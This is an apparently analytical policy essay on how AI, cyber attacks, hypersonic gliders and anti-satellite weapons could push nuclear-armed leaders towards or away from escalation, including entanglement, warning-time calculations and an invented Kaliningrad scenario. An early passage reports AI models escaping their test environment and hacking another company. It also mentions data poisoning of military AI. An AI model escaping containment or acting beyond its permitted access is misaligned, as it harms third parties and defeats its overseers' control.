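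According to Small Wars Journal (2026), military organisations can expect a shift from occasional break-ins to the continuous discovery of new weaknesses. This could affect how governments interpret an intrusion. If intrusions become routine, finding one during a crisis may look less like preparation for an attack, or it may lead officers to conclude that the enemy could disable their systems at any time. Their interpretation will probably depend on what else is happening that day.

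In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). But in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin cautions that the incident does not show that such a model could penetrate nuclear command systems.

All this evidence concerns AI as a tool for hackers. It is relevant to Saltini's argument because better hacking tools make it easier to reach the data and models an attacker would want to corrupt. It does not show how often such corruption would succeed against a military system, a question on which there is less evidence. The experts Kunertova consulted thought the most likely actions against military AI were blinding sensors, flooding software with misleading data, damaging undersea cables and spying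 on suppliers' laboratories. They ranked people as the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing hardware as the least vulnerable. These are informed judgements from interviews and a workshop, and neither Kunertova nor Saltini describes a recorded attack on a military AI system.

### Does AI bring a new kind of weakness?

Saltini believes that AI systems are exposed to cyber attacks "in ways that traditional military platforms are not". Kunertova, by contrast, concludes from a project funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but makes the consequences of an attack more serious. Once commanders depend on AI to understand a battle and choose a response, an attacker who interferes with the AI can impair the alliance's ability to act at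 all.

The disagreement between Kunertova and Saltini is partly about words. Kunertova is right that attackers would use old methods against AI, such as stealing passwords, altering files and jamming sensors. But Saltini has the better case on the narrower point that what these methods can achieve has changed. Engineers can often correct a faulty line in conventional software. A poisoned model has no such line, because what it wrongly learned is stored across a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. Removing the error may mean finding the bad data and training the model again.

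If the risks are familiar, NATO can address much of the danger with careful network security, reliable power and backup systems. If AI adds weaknesses of its own, governments also need ways to measure them, and Saltini proposes metrics for how a cyber vulnerability would affect each area where a force uses AI. These measures are compatible, and Kunertova herself wants NATO to vet the data its AI systems receive and isolate any poisoned data.

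Kunertova is more sceptical about escalation. Participants in her workshop discussed a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-controlled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered the use of a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory unacceptable. They thought the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties would determine escalation, and that the presence of AI would not by itself lower the nuclear threshold. The exercise provides little evidence about Saltini's first route, because the participants knew the drone attack was real, while that route depends on leaders being mistaken about what is happening.

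Kunertova accepts that speed and opacity could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, though she thinks the risks will most likely be manageable. She also thinks a successful attack on AI that a unit needs in order to fight may justify a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyber attacks would. This is close to Saltini's worry about a force that suddenly cannot function.

### AI as a defence

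AI can also help protect the systems that Saltini worries about. Bianco and Paul expect it to help validate data and counter information overload and deception by other machines. Kunertova adds that software trained to recognise patterns can detect stealthy intrusions and help a force overcome jamming. In nuclear warning, AI might usefully check whether a satellite image, a radar track and a network log are consistent, and show officers where they conflict. If that software failed, the officers would still have the original data.

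Models that find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that they could help security teams discover flaws first, understand how an attacker might combine them and repair them at machine speed. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but it is sound where defenders can install repairs quickly. Armed forces often cannot, because they may have to test a change to a warning system at length before they trust it, and equipment with decades-old software may have no simple repair. For such systems, faster discovery could help attackers more than defenders, at least for a time.

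Defenders may also have difficulty getting access to a suitable AI model. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to use an AI laboratory's model in their defence, but the safeguards on its cyber abilities hindered them. They used an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A NATO government defending a military network would hardly want to make that choice during a crisis, so it would need to arrange access to a suitable model and test it beforehand.

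## How can an attack on conventional forces look like an attack on nuclear ones?

A government can also misjudge the purpose of an attack that its sensors record correctly. Russian officers might know that an American missile has destroyed one of their warning radars, but not know whether the Americans meant to win a conventional war or to prepare a nuclear strike.

Conventional and nuclear forces can share sensors, communications links, bases or delivery systems, so a threat to one is also a threat to the other. Specialists call this entanglement. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at an American think tank, traced the word to the political scientist John Steinbruner in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2019). In 2000 Steinbruner pointed out that radars vital to Russia's nuclear deterrent would be so close to any fighting in Central Europe that even a minor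 conflict could reach them. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) extended the concern to shared systems in orbit or far from the front, which non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten.

### What the two kinds of force share

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning engines, giving the first sign of a possible nuclear attack. They matter most to Russia and the United States, which stand ready to launch before incoming missiles land, according to SIPRI's *The role of space systems in nuclear deterrence* (2023). The first American early-warning satellites watched for Soviet intercontinental missiles. Newer ones can also detect the shorter-range missiles of a regional war (Stone, *Orbital Vigilance*, 2022). The same satellite can therefore warn Washington of a nuclear strike and help missile defences counter a conventional one.

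Some ground radars also have two roles. Russia uses its warning radars to track objects in space, which could help it attack satellites, according to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018). On the NATO side, the radar at Fylingdales in northern England is part of the American warning network. *For Better or For Worse* (Acton, 2019) judged it the only large radar in that network likely to play a significant part in defending against non-nuclear ballistic missiles. Russia would have a reason to destroy the radar if it planned to fire such missiles at air bases in western Europe.

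Russia and the United States both have dual-capable bombers and fighters, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Russia keeps its strategic bombers at the same bases as other aircraft, and some ports in both countries host nuclear-armed submarines alongside conventionally armed ones. Communication satellites and transmitters carry orders to both conventional and nuclear forces.

Governments mostly did not create this overlap on purpose. Russian contributors to a Carnegie Endowment study say that bases in their country are shared to save money and for administrative convenience, rather than for deterrence. According to Acton, cost-cutting after the Cold War also left the US nuclear command network with fewer spare systems, so each remaining system matters more.

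Overlap becomes dangerous when war plans call for attacks on the shared systems. In 2019, Acton gave the example of the Baltic states, where NATO had few forces and relied on rapid reinforcement. To give reinforcements time to arrive, he wrote, the United States would probably launch conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including against command and warning systems. A larger garrison would make such strikes less necessary, though Moscow would find it provocative. NATO has since enlarged its forces in the region, and Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, so the United States may be under somewhat less pressure to strike deep inside Russia.

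### How a conventional strike could lead to escalation

Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks", because the attacker wants to win a conventional war and damages the nuclear system in the process. He describes three ways they could lead to escalation.

One risk is crisis instability, in which a government that fears for its nuclear forces takes dangerous precautions or, at worst, uses the weapons first. Acton and colleagues think Russia and China are more prone to this than the United States, which has little reason at present to fear a disarming strike. A Russian admiral may be unable to tell whether NATO is hunting his attack submarines or the ones that carry ballistic missiles. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could make this worse, since a navy may use them more aggressively when it has no crew at risk. NATO could also hit a nuclear weapon by mistake. Russia might send nuclear-armed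 bombers into the air to keep them safe, and a NATO fighter pilot might attack one, thinking it was on a conventional mission.

Without using nuclear weapons, Russia could respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or threatening nuclear retaliation, but any of these steps might convince the United States that Russia was about to strike. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars then failed or detected an attack. In extreme circumstances, Acton and colleagues write, Russia might carry out limited nuclear strikes to frighten the United States into stopping.

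Another mechanism, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning, could affect Washington. In his European example, from Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia attacks American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past NATO's defences. Because those satellites also help protect the United States itself, American officials could misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear one, even if they didn't fear for their own nuclear weapons.

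The last mechanism, the damage-limitation window, comes from American strategy. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy many of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons and shoot down some of those already launched. To find mobile launchers, it would need sophisticated sensors and communications. If an enemy attacked these systems during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they were about to lose the chance to limit the damage, and act while they still could.

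Some readers took Acton to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China, so he later added a preface saying that it could not. He argues that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option of trying, even though it would almost certainly fail, partly because they might not understand how poor the odds were.

A cyber intrusion could set off any of these mechanisms without damaging anything. Officers who find foreign code in a warning network may be unable to tell whether the intruder meant to collect intelligence or disable the system. Moscow would face this problem in the Baltic illustration.

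To discourage such attacks, the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks opponents might dismiss it as bluster. They might then attack a shared satellite, believing it to be an ordinary military target, while Washington believed it had made clear that the satellite was not one.

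### What attacks on NC3 can cause

Bianco and Paul use the results of an ELN workshop in London in November 2023 to describe what a state might face after an attack damaged its NC3. They have deliberate attacks in mind, but incidental damage would have much the same effects.

If an attack breaks the victim's chain of command, the victim could lose control of its own forces. Orders may arrive late or not at all, which raises the risk of unauthorised or accidental use of nuclear weapons. Bianco and Paul also worry that an automated system might wrongly trigger retaliation. They mention Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which supposedly lets Russia launch its missiles even after an enemy has destroyed its command chain and killed the missile crews. Experts disagree about whether Perimeter exists.

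Leaders could also lose track of incoming threats and the condition of their own forces. A damaged system might produce false alarms or fail to show real attacks, and leaders would need longer to verify what it reported. Meanwhile, opponents who could no longer judge the country's control over its weapons might assume the worst and raise their own alert levels.

Damage to NC3 could weaken deterrence too. A victim that sees the attack as an attempt to kill its leaders or disarm it will be more tempted to strike first. But a rival that notices the weakness may also become bolder and escalate deliberately. The damage might also cut the links that both governments need to arrange a ceasefire.

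These effects don't all make nuclear use more likely. Leaders who have lost their warning system may fire early because they expect an attack, or they may wait because they know too little. Bianco and Paul treat delay as a danger because it could mean that deterrence fails in a fast-moving crisis, but leaders need delay after a false alarm.

The effects would also differ between countries. Britain's whole deterrent is on submarines, so it could lose a warning radar and still retaliate, as long as the prime minister's orders reached the submarine. Russia has more of its strategic force in silos and on mobile launchers, and it plans for the possibility of launching on warning, so losing a warning satellite would put its president under greater pressure.

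### Why the 2021 workshop singled out shorter-range weapons

At the ELN's pilot workshop, the danger of misinterpretation seemed greatest for non-strategic, low-yield and dual-capable weapons. According to Kubiak and colleagues, decisions about non-strategic weapons follow different criteria from decisions about strategic ones. Officers at the tactical level concentrate on what enemy forces can do and are doing, and on following orders and plans. At the strategic level, the psychology and history of the enemy's leaders matter more. Kubiak and colleagues fear that several technological threats at once could hasten a decision to use non-strategic weapons. If safeguards prove impossible, they suggest considering other ways to remove the risk. They don't specify any, but one possibility would be to withdraw the weapons from forward bases.

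Entanglement is one reason these weapons are a special problem. Several European members of NATO fly fighters that can carry American B61 nuclear bombs. Those fighters would also be among the alliance's best conventional aircraft, so Russia would want to attack their airfields early in a war. NATO would then have to decide whether Russia was trying to ground the fighters or to destroy the bombs stored nearby. Russia would face a similar question if NATO attacked its Iskander launchers, which can fire conventional or nuclear missiles. Russia has used them throughout the war in Ukraine.

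Because these weapons are near the fighting, a commander might expect to lose them within hours. He could ask for permission to use them, but Durkalec and colleagues note that every major nuclear power appears to have taken steps to prevent unauthorised use, and that the decision would almost certainly go to the national leader. This central control is a strong safeguard against a panicking commander, but it offers less protection when several commanders are telling the leader at once that the weapons will soon be gone.

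### Oreshnik and the unknown warhead

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a missile factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, thought this was probably the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, although Russia fired it over less than intermediate range. They linked it to the RS-26 Rubezh, an earlier Russian missile whose range is on the border between intermediate and intercontinental. According to *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, published by the state outlet Sputnik, President Putin said the warhead was non-nuclear and the strike was retaliation for Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against Russian territory.

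By 11 September 2026, Russia had fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine three times, each time with six warheads (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). One strike hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. None of the warheads was nuclear, but Russian officials say the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and radar operators cannot tell whether a missile in flight is carrying them.

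When Russia struck Dnipro in 2024, even the type of missile was unclear at first. Ukraine's air force reported an intercontinental one. Trevithick (2024), in *Conventionally Armed ICBM Concept Highlighted By Unprecedented Russian Missile Attack On Ukraine*, wrote the next day that it was not. The mistake had no nuclear consequences, partly because Washington was not taken by surprise. The Pentagon said Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch, through a channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risks. The strike therefore provides little evidence about how governments would react to an unannounced launch. In a war with NATO, Russia might well give no notice, because a warning would help the defenders.

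If Russia fired one Oreshnik missile at a NATO air base without notice, the alliance's leaders would not know whether its warheads were nuclear until they landed, perhaps minutes later. But they would have little reason to respond before then, because one missile could not destroy the American, British and French submarines at sea, which could still retaliate. Waiting would be harder if dozens of missiles were flying towards command centres and nuclear bases, or if NATO had already lost its warning satellites.

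The missile's accuracy also affects what an observer might infer from a launch. *Oreshnik Misses*, an article in the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), describes a leaked Russian factory letter suggesting that a guidance fault may be causing the Oreshnik to miss by tens of kilometres. If so, conventional warheads would be nearly useless against an air base, and NATO analysts might therefore think a nuclear attack more likely. A missile aimed at an ordinary military target could also land near a nuclear one.

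Russia has little incentive to clear up the ambiguity. In September 2026 a member of the defence committee of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, threatened a fourth Oreshnik strike in revenge for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on Sochi. Conventional missiles hit Ukraine almost every day, so this threat stood out largely because people associate the Oreshnik with nuclear war.

### Do hypersonic missiles shorten decision time?

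ELN publications differ on whether hypersonic missiles belong among the technologies to worry about. In February 2022, Durkalec and colleagues, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, counted them among the technologies that compress decision times, along with drone swarms, autonomous systems and weapons that physically destroy satellites. Bianco and Paul left them out of the GSA Framework in July 2024. Drawing on Futter's 2021 paper, they noted that some ballistic missiles already fly as fast, and that advanced ballistic and cruise missiles can already evade defences, manoeuvre and strike accurately. They also thought it unclear whether the newer missiles would transform the strategic balance.

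A calculation helps to judge the two positions. A rocket lifts a hypersonic glide vehicle and releases it to glide through the upper atmosphere, far below the path of a long-range ballistic missile. Because the Earth is curved, a radar on the ground detects the lower object later. The distance to the radar horizon, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 times the square root of the target's height in metres:

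- For a glider at a height of 40 km: 4.12 × √40,000 ≈ 820 km.
- For a ballistic missile at a height of 300 km: 4.12 × √300,000 ≈ 2,260 km.

Both distances are slight overestimates, because the formula assumes that air bends the radar beam around the Earth, and there is very little air at these heights.

Durkalec and colleagues define hypersonic weapons as those that fly at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 km per second. Suppose that a glider and a ballistic missile both fly at this minimum speed towards a target 3,000 km away, that the radar is beside the target, and that a satellite reports each launch after one minute.

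| | Ballistic missile | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Warning from a satellite | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Warning from the radar alone | 22 minutes | 8 minutes |

The defender gets 14 fewer minutes of radar warning for the glider than for the ballistic missile, though both take the same time to arrive. If both missiles flew twice as fast, the flight would last about 15 minutes, and radar would give 11 minutes of warning for the ballistic missile and 4 for the glider. Real missiles differ in their speeds and paths, and a radar closer to the launch site would detect either one earlier. But radar would still detect the glider later as long as it flew much lower.

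A working satellite restores most of the lost warning, because both missiles are launched by a hot rocket, which the satellite can detect. According to Acton, warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect a glider's launch, and might be able to track the glider afterwards. But a glider can change direction, so officers cannot predict its target precisely. If they insist on radar confirmation before advising the president to act, they will get it 22 minutes before the ballistic missile hits, but only 8 minutes before the glider does.

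Durkalec and colleagues were therefore right to include hypersonic missiles, but their claim that these "compress decision times" needs qualifying. Gliders reduce the time left to respond after radar confirms an attack, and they reduce the total warning time for a state without working early-warning satellites, but their flight is not necessarily shorter.

Bianco and Paul's reasons are accurate, and Futter had already made a good case that enthusiasts exaggerate what the missiles can do. But Bianco and Paul's reasons concern speed, manoeuvre and the strategic balance. The framework is about NC3 and nuclear decisions, for which the length of the warning matters more. A ballistic missile may fly as fast as a glider, but radars can detect it early because it rises so high.

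Leaving out hypersonic missiles also obscures how they interact with anti-satellite weapons. In the example, an attack that disables the satellite reduces the defender's warning by 6 minutes for the ballistic missile and 20 minutes for the glider. Bianco and Paul include anti-satellite weapons in their framework, but their list would not prompt a government to examine this combination. Including the missiles was the better choice for a project about technologies acting together, even if their effect on their own is modest.

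Gliders could also increase entanglement. If the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia would rely on its warning satellites to detect them. Those satellites, which may have had no role in a conventional war before, would then be useful in one, and American commanders would have a new reason to attack them.

### Would separate forces be safer?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject most of this argument. They object that writers on entanglement rarely explain why a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war after losing a radar or some missiles. They think most of these writers rely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state would rather fire its nuclear weapons than have an enemy destroy them. Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other options. A Russian president could move the surviving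 weapons, retaliate with conventional ones or seek a ceasefire, whereas using nuclear weapons would invite the nuclear attack he feared.

This is a serious objection to crisis instability as a direct cause of nuclear use. It is weaker against misinterpreted warning, where a leader acts because he believes a nuclear attack is coming, not to avoid wasting his weapons. The objection also does not address the steps before nuclear use. Leaders may well put forces on alert or prepare missiles for launch without intending to fire them, and a false alarm is more dangerous once they have done so.

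Kroenig and Massa also find no case in which dual-capable systems led to nuclear escalation in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan, although states used or threatened to use such systems for decades. The war in Ukraine has since added examples. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars at Armavir in May 2024, or when they destroyed bombers belonging to its nuclear forces in June 2025.

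These cases show that automatic escalation is very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about a war between NATO and Russia. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not mistake Ukraine's attack on the radar for the start of a nuclear strike, and no nuclear power has yet destroyed another's warning satellites. Kroenig and Massa's evidence is therefore too limited to support their conclusion that the United States can keep targeting its adversaries' dual-use systems without undue risk.

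Their brief also claims that dual-use systems may on balance strengthen stability, for example by deterring attacks. If Russia knows that an American satellite supports both missile defence and nuclear warning, it may leave the satellite alone. Acton and colleagues accept that a similar logic applies in China, which may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces because mixing them helps protect its conventional missiles from American attack.

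Whether sharing makes nuclear war less likely depends on how well it deters attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite with only conventional tasks has a 20% chance of being attacked in a war, and that 1% of such attacks lead to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use is then 0.2%. If the satellite also provides nuclear warning, suppose the chance of an attack halves to 10%, but the chance that an attack leads to nuclear use rises to 5%. The risk is then 0.5%. Sharing would have to cut the chance of an attack below 4% to bring the risk under the original 0.2%. Acton doubts that sharing would deter attacks that well, because Russia and China would have strong military incentives to attack American warning systems in a conventional war.

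The comparison is incomplete, because a state that separates its forces still needs a nuclear warning system. It would have to buy a second set of satellites, radars or communication links, and Acton and colleagues expect the cost to be a significant barrier for Russia. There is also little demand for this spending, because few people in Moscow or Beijing regard inadvertent escalation as a serious danger. Acton and colleagues think this confidence increases the danger, because leaders who dismiss the possibility in peacetime are more likely to see a deliberate nuclear threat in an ambiguous attack.

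Separation would also reveal which forces are nuclear. If Russia kept its nuclear-armed missiles at distinct bases, NATO could avoid them in a conventional war, but it would also know where to aim if it wanted to disarm Russia. A government that fears a disarming strike would rather keep its enemy uncertain. This objection is weaker for warning satellites in high orbits, whose positions other states can already track. Russia or the United States could reserve some of these satellites for nuclear warning and announce it, which would make any pledge not to attack NC3 more concrete. The other side would still have to trust the announcement, because it could not easily check whether the satellites were also sending data to conventional missile defences.

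## When could these technologies push leaders towards nuclear use, and when away from it?

A president who loses a warning satellite or finds an intruder in a command network still has to decide how to respond. In February 2022 the ELN published a report by Durkalec and two colleagues at Livermore that follows such a leader through an entire war, from the first nuclear threat to an all-out exchange. They concluded that combinations of new technologies could push the leader towards nuclear use or away from it at every stage.

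### A regional war in the late 2020s

They start from a regional conventional war because they see a growing consensus that a nuclear war would most likely begin that way, in Europe or Asia. A leader in such a war would face several nuclear decisions, possibly in quick succession, and each decision would affect the options available at the next.

The European Leadership Network focuses on 2025–2030 to cover technologies that today's leaders will have to deal with. Most comparable studies are about technologies that will mature in the 2040s. The nearer date excludes some of the more exotic possibilities. For instance, most experts did not expect useful quantum computers by 2030, though quantum sensors and navigation might arrive sooner.

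Durkalec and colleagues describe a generic leader of a nuclear-armed state. They assume that these states are similar enough to discuss together, while accepting that their politics, cultures and armed forces differ. The analysis therefore applies widely but is less precise, because the same attack would worry Britain and Russia for different reasons.

### Five decisions and six questions

The leader may face five decisions, in increasing order of violence:

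- whether to send a nuclear signal, or answer one;
- whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons, on a limited scale;
- how to respond if the enemy does so;
- whether to widen the nuclear attacks;
- whether to begin an all-out nuclear war.

Durkalec and colleagues ask six questions about each technology. Three concern the context, meaning the conditions that affect how a leader decides without changing what the leader wants. They compare this to gambling, where people take bigger risks to avoid losing a sum of money than to win the same sum, although the money is worth the same to them. The three questions are whether, in a war, the leader understands the situation, has the time and means to weigh the options and consult allies, and can control the nuclear forces.

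When leaders choose between showing nuclear resolve and holding back, the remaining questions are what an action would achieve, how likely it is to cause unwanted escalation, and whether the forces can carry it out.

Five decisions and six questions make 30 boxes in a table. Durkalec and colleagues put both a plus and a minus in every one.

### Sending a signal

Nuclear signals, such as public threats, exercises and higher states of alert, have a mixed record. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders noticed a large American nuclear alert, but the general mobilisation around the Caribbean seems to have impressed them more, and Khrushchev's memoirs do not mention the alert. Even a successful signal can have unexpected results. Trinkunas and Lin describe how Russian nuclear threats slowed American arms deliveries to Ukraine, and how Ukraine then put more effort into developing its own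 cruise missiles and heavy drones.

New technologies could make a signal more dangerous. In one of the report's examples, a state holds a nuclear exercise while launching a cyberattack on its rival's NC3 and temporarily blinding the rival's satellites. The rival could take this as preparation for a nuclear attack. Durkalec and colleagues also suggest that a state could hack its rival's reconnaissance satellites and point them at the exercise to emphasise its importance. If the rival discovered the hack, its concern would probably extend well beyond the exercise.

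Technology could also make nuclear signals unnecessary. Drones and satellites, with AI to analyse their data, might show that a rival is not preparing its nuclear forces. A leader who still wanted to show resolve could test an anti-satellite weapon or briefly disable an air-defence unit with a cyber attack. However, such signals are easier to overlook than nuclear ones, and players in war games have had trouble connecting events in cyberspace with real-world stakes.

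The plus and minus signs in this part of the table describe a leader's incentives, which can differ from the actual level of risk. In the exercise example, Durkalec and colleagues count the danger of misinterpretation as a reason for restraint, because it makes signalling less attractive to a leader who foresees it. But a leader who does not foresee it will send the signal anyway, and the danger then makes nuclear war more likely.

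### Using nuclear weapons first

Limited first use could range from a demonstration that kills nobody to a strike on important infrastructure. A leader might order it to avoid defeat, to shock the enemy into stopping, to destroy particular targets, or because the enemy seems about to launch a disarming attack.

Fear of losing the ability to strike later could push a leader towards using nuclear weapons. If hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and attacks on satellites speed up the war and threaten command links, the leader may act earlier than planned. Planning software could make nuclear use more tempting by showing how a small strike would help defeat the enemy's army.

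Once the enemy has actually damaged those links, a leader who can barely communicate with the nuclear forces may doubt that a limited strike would work, and hold back instead. The most dangerous period may therefore come when a leader still controls the forces but expects to lose that control.

The main argument for restraint is that a leader could achieve the same military result without nuclear weapons. Cyber and anti-satellite attacks, combined with precise conventional missiles, might destroy or disrupt enough command posts and forces to match a limited nuclear strike. Durkalec and colleagues doubt that the psychological effect would be as great, because nuclear weapons have a unique symbolic importance.

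A more serious problem is that the enemy's NC3 is among the targets they mention. Attacking it might spare the attacker a decision about nuclear use but force one on the victim, who would fear losing the ability to strike. Trinkunas and Lin write that advanced conventional weapons give leaders an alternative to crossing the nuclear threshold, but that an attacker may calculate that a rival will hesitate to use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack, even one that significantly damages the rival's nuclear forces.

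Missile defences could also encourage restraint by making a very small nuclear attack unreliable. Suppose a defence has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of stopping each incoming missile, independently of the others. A single missile then has only a 20% chance of getting through. For at least a 90% chance that one or more get through, the attacker needs 11 missiles, because the chance that all 11 are stopped is 0.8^11, or about 9%. The enemy would be unlikely to regard 11 nuclear missiles as a limited attack, so the attacker would have to choose between backing down and risking a much larger war.

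### A worked example: Kaliningrad

Recent events around Kaliningrad provide a setting for the first two decisions. In late September 2026 Russia warned that it would be ready to use all its weapons, including nuclear ones, if NATO tried to isolate Kaliningrad, according to *NATO presses ahead with 'Steadfast Noon' nuclear drill after Russia's nuclear warning* (Cook, 2026). Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, has Russia's main Baltic naval base and nuclear-capable Iskander missiles.

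A nuclear exercise can be both routine and a signal. On 8 October NATO announced that its annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, would begin in Italy five days later. Nassima Barrows, NATO's head of nuclear policy, called it routine and said the alliance had seen no alarming change in Russia's nuclear posture. NATO also said the exercise was not directed against any country and would involve no live weapons. But Mark Rutte said it sent "a clear message of unity and resolve", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026).

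The rest of this example is invented. In the autumn of 2028, NATO and Russian troops are fighting in Lithuania, and NATO has closed the sea and air routes to Kaliningrad. Steadfast Noon is due to begin in a week. NATO's leaders have to decide whether to go ahead with the exercise, knowing that Moscow will treat it as a signal.

In one version of the scenario, a NATO country dazzles two Russian reconnaissance satellites with lasers on the first day to hide a convoy of reinforcements. A cyber unit breaks into a command network in Kaliningrad to disrupt air defences, without knowing that the Iskander missile brigade uses the same network. Both actions have a conventional purpose. But officers in Moscow see nuclear-capable aircraft taking off while their satellites are blinded and an intruder is inside a network that carries nuclear orders. In response, the Russian president puts his nuclear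 forces on alert.

In another version, NATO's satellites and drones find no sign that Russia is moving nuclear warheads. Secure communications let the allied governments discuss this within hours. They postpone the exercise and instead use a cyber attack to disable one Russian air-defence radar for an hour, to show what they could do. Better awareness and more time to deliberate have improved the context of the decision, and cyber capabilities have given NATO another choice.

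The second decision comes ten days later, when the Russian president considers a single low-yield nuclear strike on a Baltic port where NATO reinforcements arrive. The garrison in Kaliningrad is close to defeat. NATO has destroyed half of the Iskander launchers, and links to the others fail for hours at a time. His commanders expect to lose the remaining launchers within two days. A planning program predicts that the strike would close the port for weeks and kill relatively few civilians.

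The president also has reasons to wait. His staff can offer a plan to close the port with conventional missiles and a cyber attack on its cranes and railway signals. Russian drones show NATO's ground forces halting at the border of Kaliningrad. The port's missile defences might stop a single missile. Russia's submarines and long-range missiles are intact, so it could still retaliate if it lost the Iskanders.

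The president could hear all of this in one meeting, and his decision would depend on how much the loss of Kaliningrad mattered to him and which reports he believed. Durkalec and colleagues expect a leader's trust in such systems to depend on how they performed earlier in the conflict. If the software wrongly reported a NATO landing in the first week, the president may ignore an accurate and reassuring report in the second. If NATO had earlier disabled the radar as a signal, Russian engineers may have found and fixed the weakness, leaving NATO unable to use it again to protect its convoy.

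### Responding to a limited nuclear attack

The third decision is how to respond to a limited nuclear attack on a leader's country or forces. The leader can reply with a nuclear attack on the same scale or a much larger one, use other weapons, or continue the conventional war. Failing to retaliate might invite another attack. But retaliation cannot undo the damage, could lead to further strikes that destroy whole continents, and may serve no purpose if the attacked side is already winning the war.

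AI could make nuclear retaliation more attractive by finding and tracking targets quickly, while cyber, anti-satellite and electronic attacks help weapons get through the enemy's defences. Together, these technologies might convince a leader that a small strike would succeed, when otherwise the only nuclear option might be a disproportionate one. They could therefore make nuclear retaliation more likely but also smaller.

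Sensors that show how large an incoming attack is and where it is heading reduce the pressure on leaders to launch nuclear weapons on warning. Leaders might also respond without nuclear weapons, using cyber attacks, attacks on satellites and precise conventional strikes that could disable part of the enemy's nuclear force or other important infrastructure.

Durkalec and colleagues warn that a non-nuclear reply also has risks, because its secondary effects may be hard to predict and could enrage the enemy. If earlier fighting has badly damaged the enemy's warning systems, even conventional long-range missiles might look like an attack on its nuclear forces. A leader could then conclude that a carefully limited nuclear reply is safer. This reasoning is weak, because an enemy with damaged sensors would also have trouble seeing that the nuclear reply was limited.

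### Widening the attacks

If the first nuclear strikes do not end the war, a leader may consider attacking the enemy's homeland, perhaps with dozens of nuclear weapons. Cyber and anti-satellite attacks, combined with hypersonic missiles and uncrewed aircraft, could disable the air defences, command posts and early-warning systems that would hinder such an attack. This might persuade the leader that a limited strike on the homeland is feasible.

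But the preparations make it harder to keep the war limited. An enemy that can no longer see clearly or communicate could panic and mistake the strike for an all-out attack on its leadership. The attacker may also be too confident that it can control what happens next.

To avoid nuclear use at this stage, a leader would need what Durkalec and colleagues call an "ace in the hole", a non-nuclear attack planned for this moment and powerful enough to make the enemy negotiate. It would have to work quickly, despite countermeasures and without dangerous side effects. That is a lot to expect when large cyber attacks and conventional strikes may already have failed.

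A more modest hope is that surveillance and communications will still work and help both sides avoid miscalculation. They would have less influence on an authoritarian ruler who believed that only nuclear escalation could save his regime or his life.

### All-out nuclear war

The last decision is whether to launch an attack that could involve hundreds of nuclear explosions. The leader may hope to limit the damage to his own country by destroying the enemy's remaining weapons. Quantum sensors to detect submarines, sensors dropped from aircraft to follow mobile missiles, and any cyber weapons still available could make this seem possible. A desperate leader might accept a high error rate, since destroying even some of the weapons would reduce the damage.

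Better analysis could also show that the attack would fail. Suppose the enemy has 300 usable warheads left, and the attack destroys 90% of them. The remaining 30 could still devastate the attacker's largest cities. Technologies that help nuclear forces survive encourage restraint because they make such retaliation more certain.

Against the United States or Russia, a 90% success rate would be very optimistic. Roberts's survey reports Katarzyna Kubiak's judgement that quantum sensors will not make the oceans fully transparent in the short to medium term. The temptation to attack is more plausible against a country with a small arsenal, as Durkalec and colleagues recognise. But by this stage the fighting may have destroyed many of the sensors the attacker needs.

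### Why the same tools can have opposite effects

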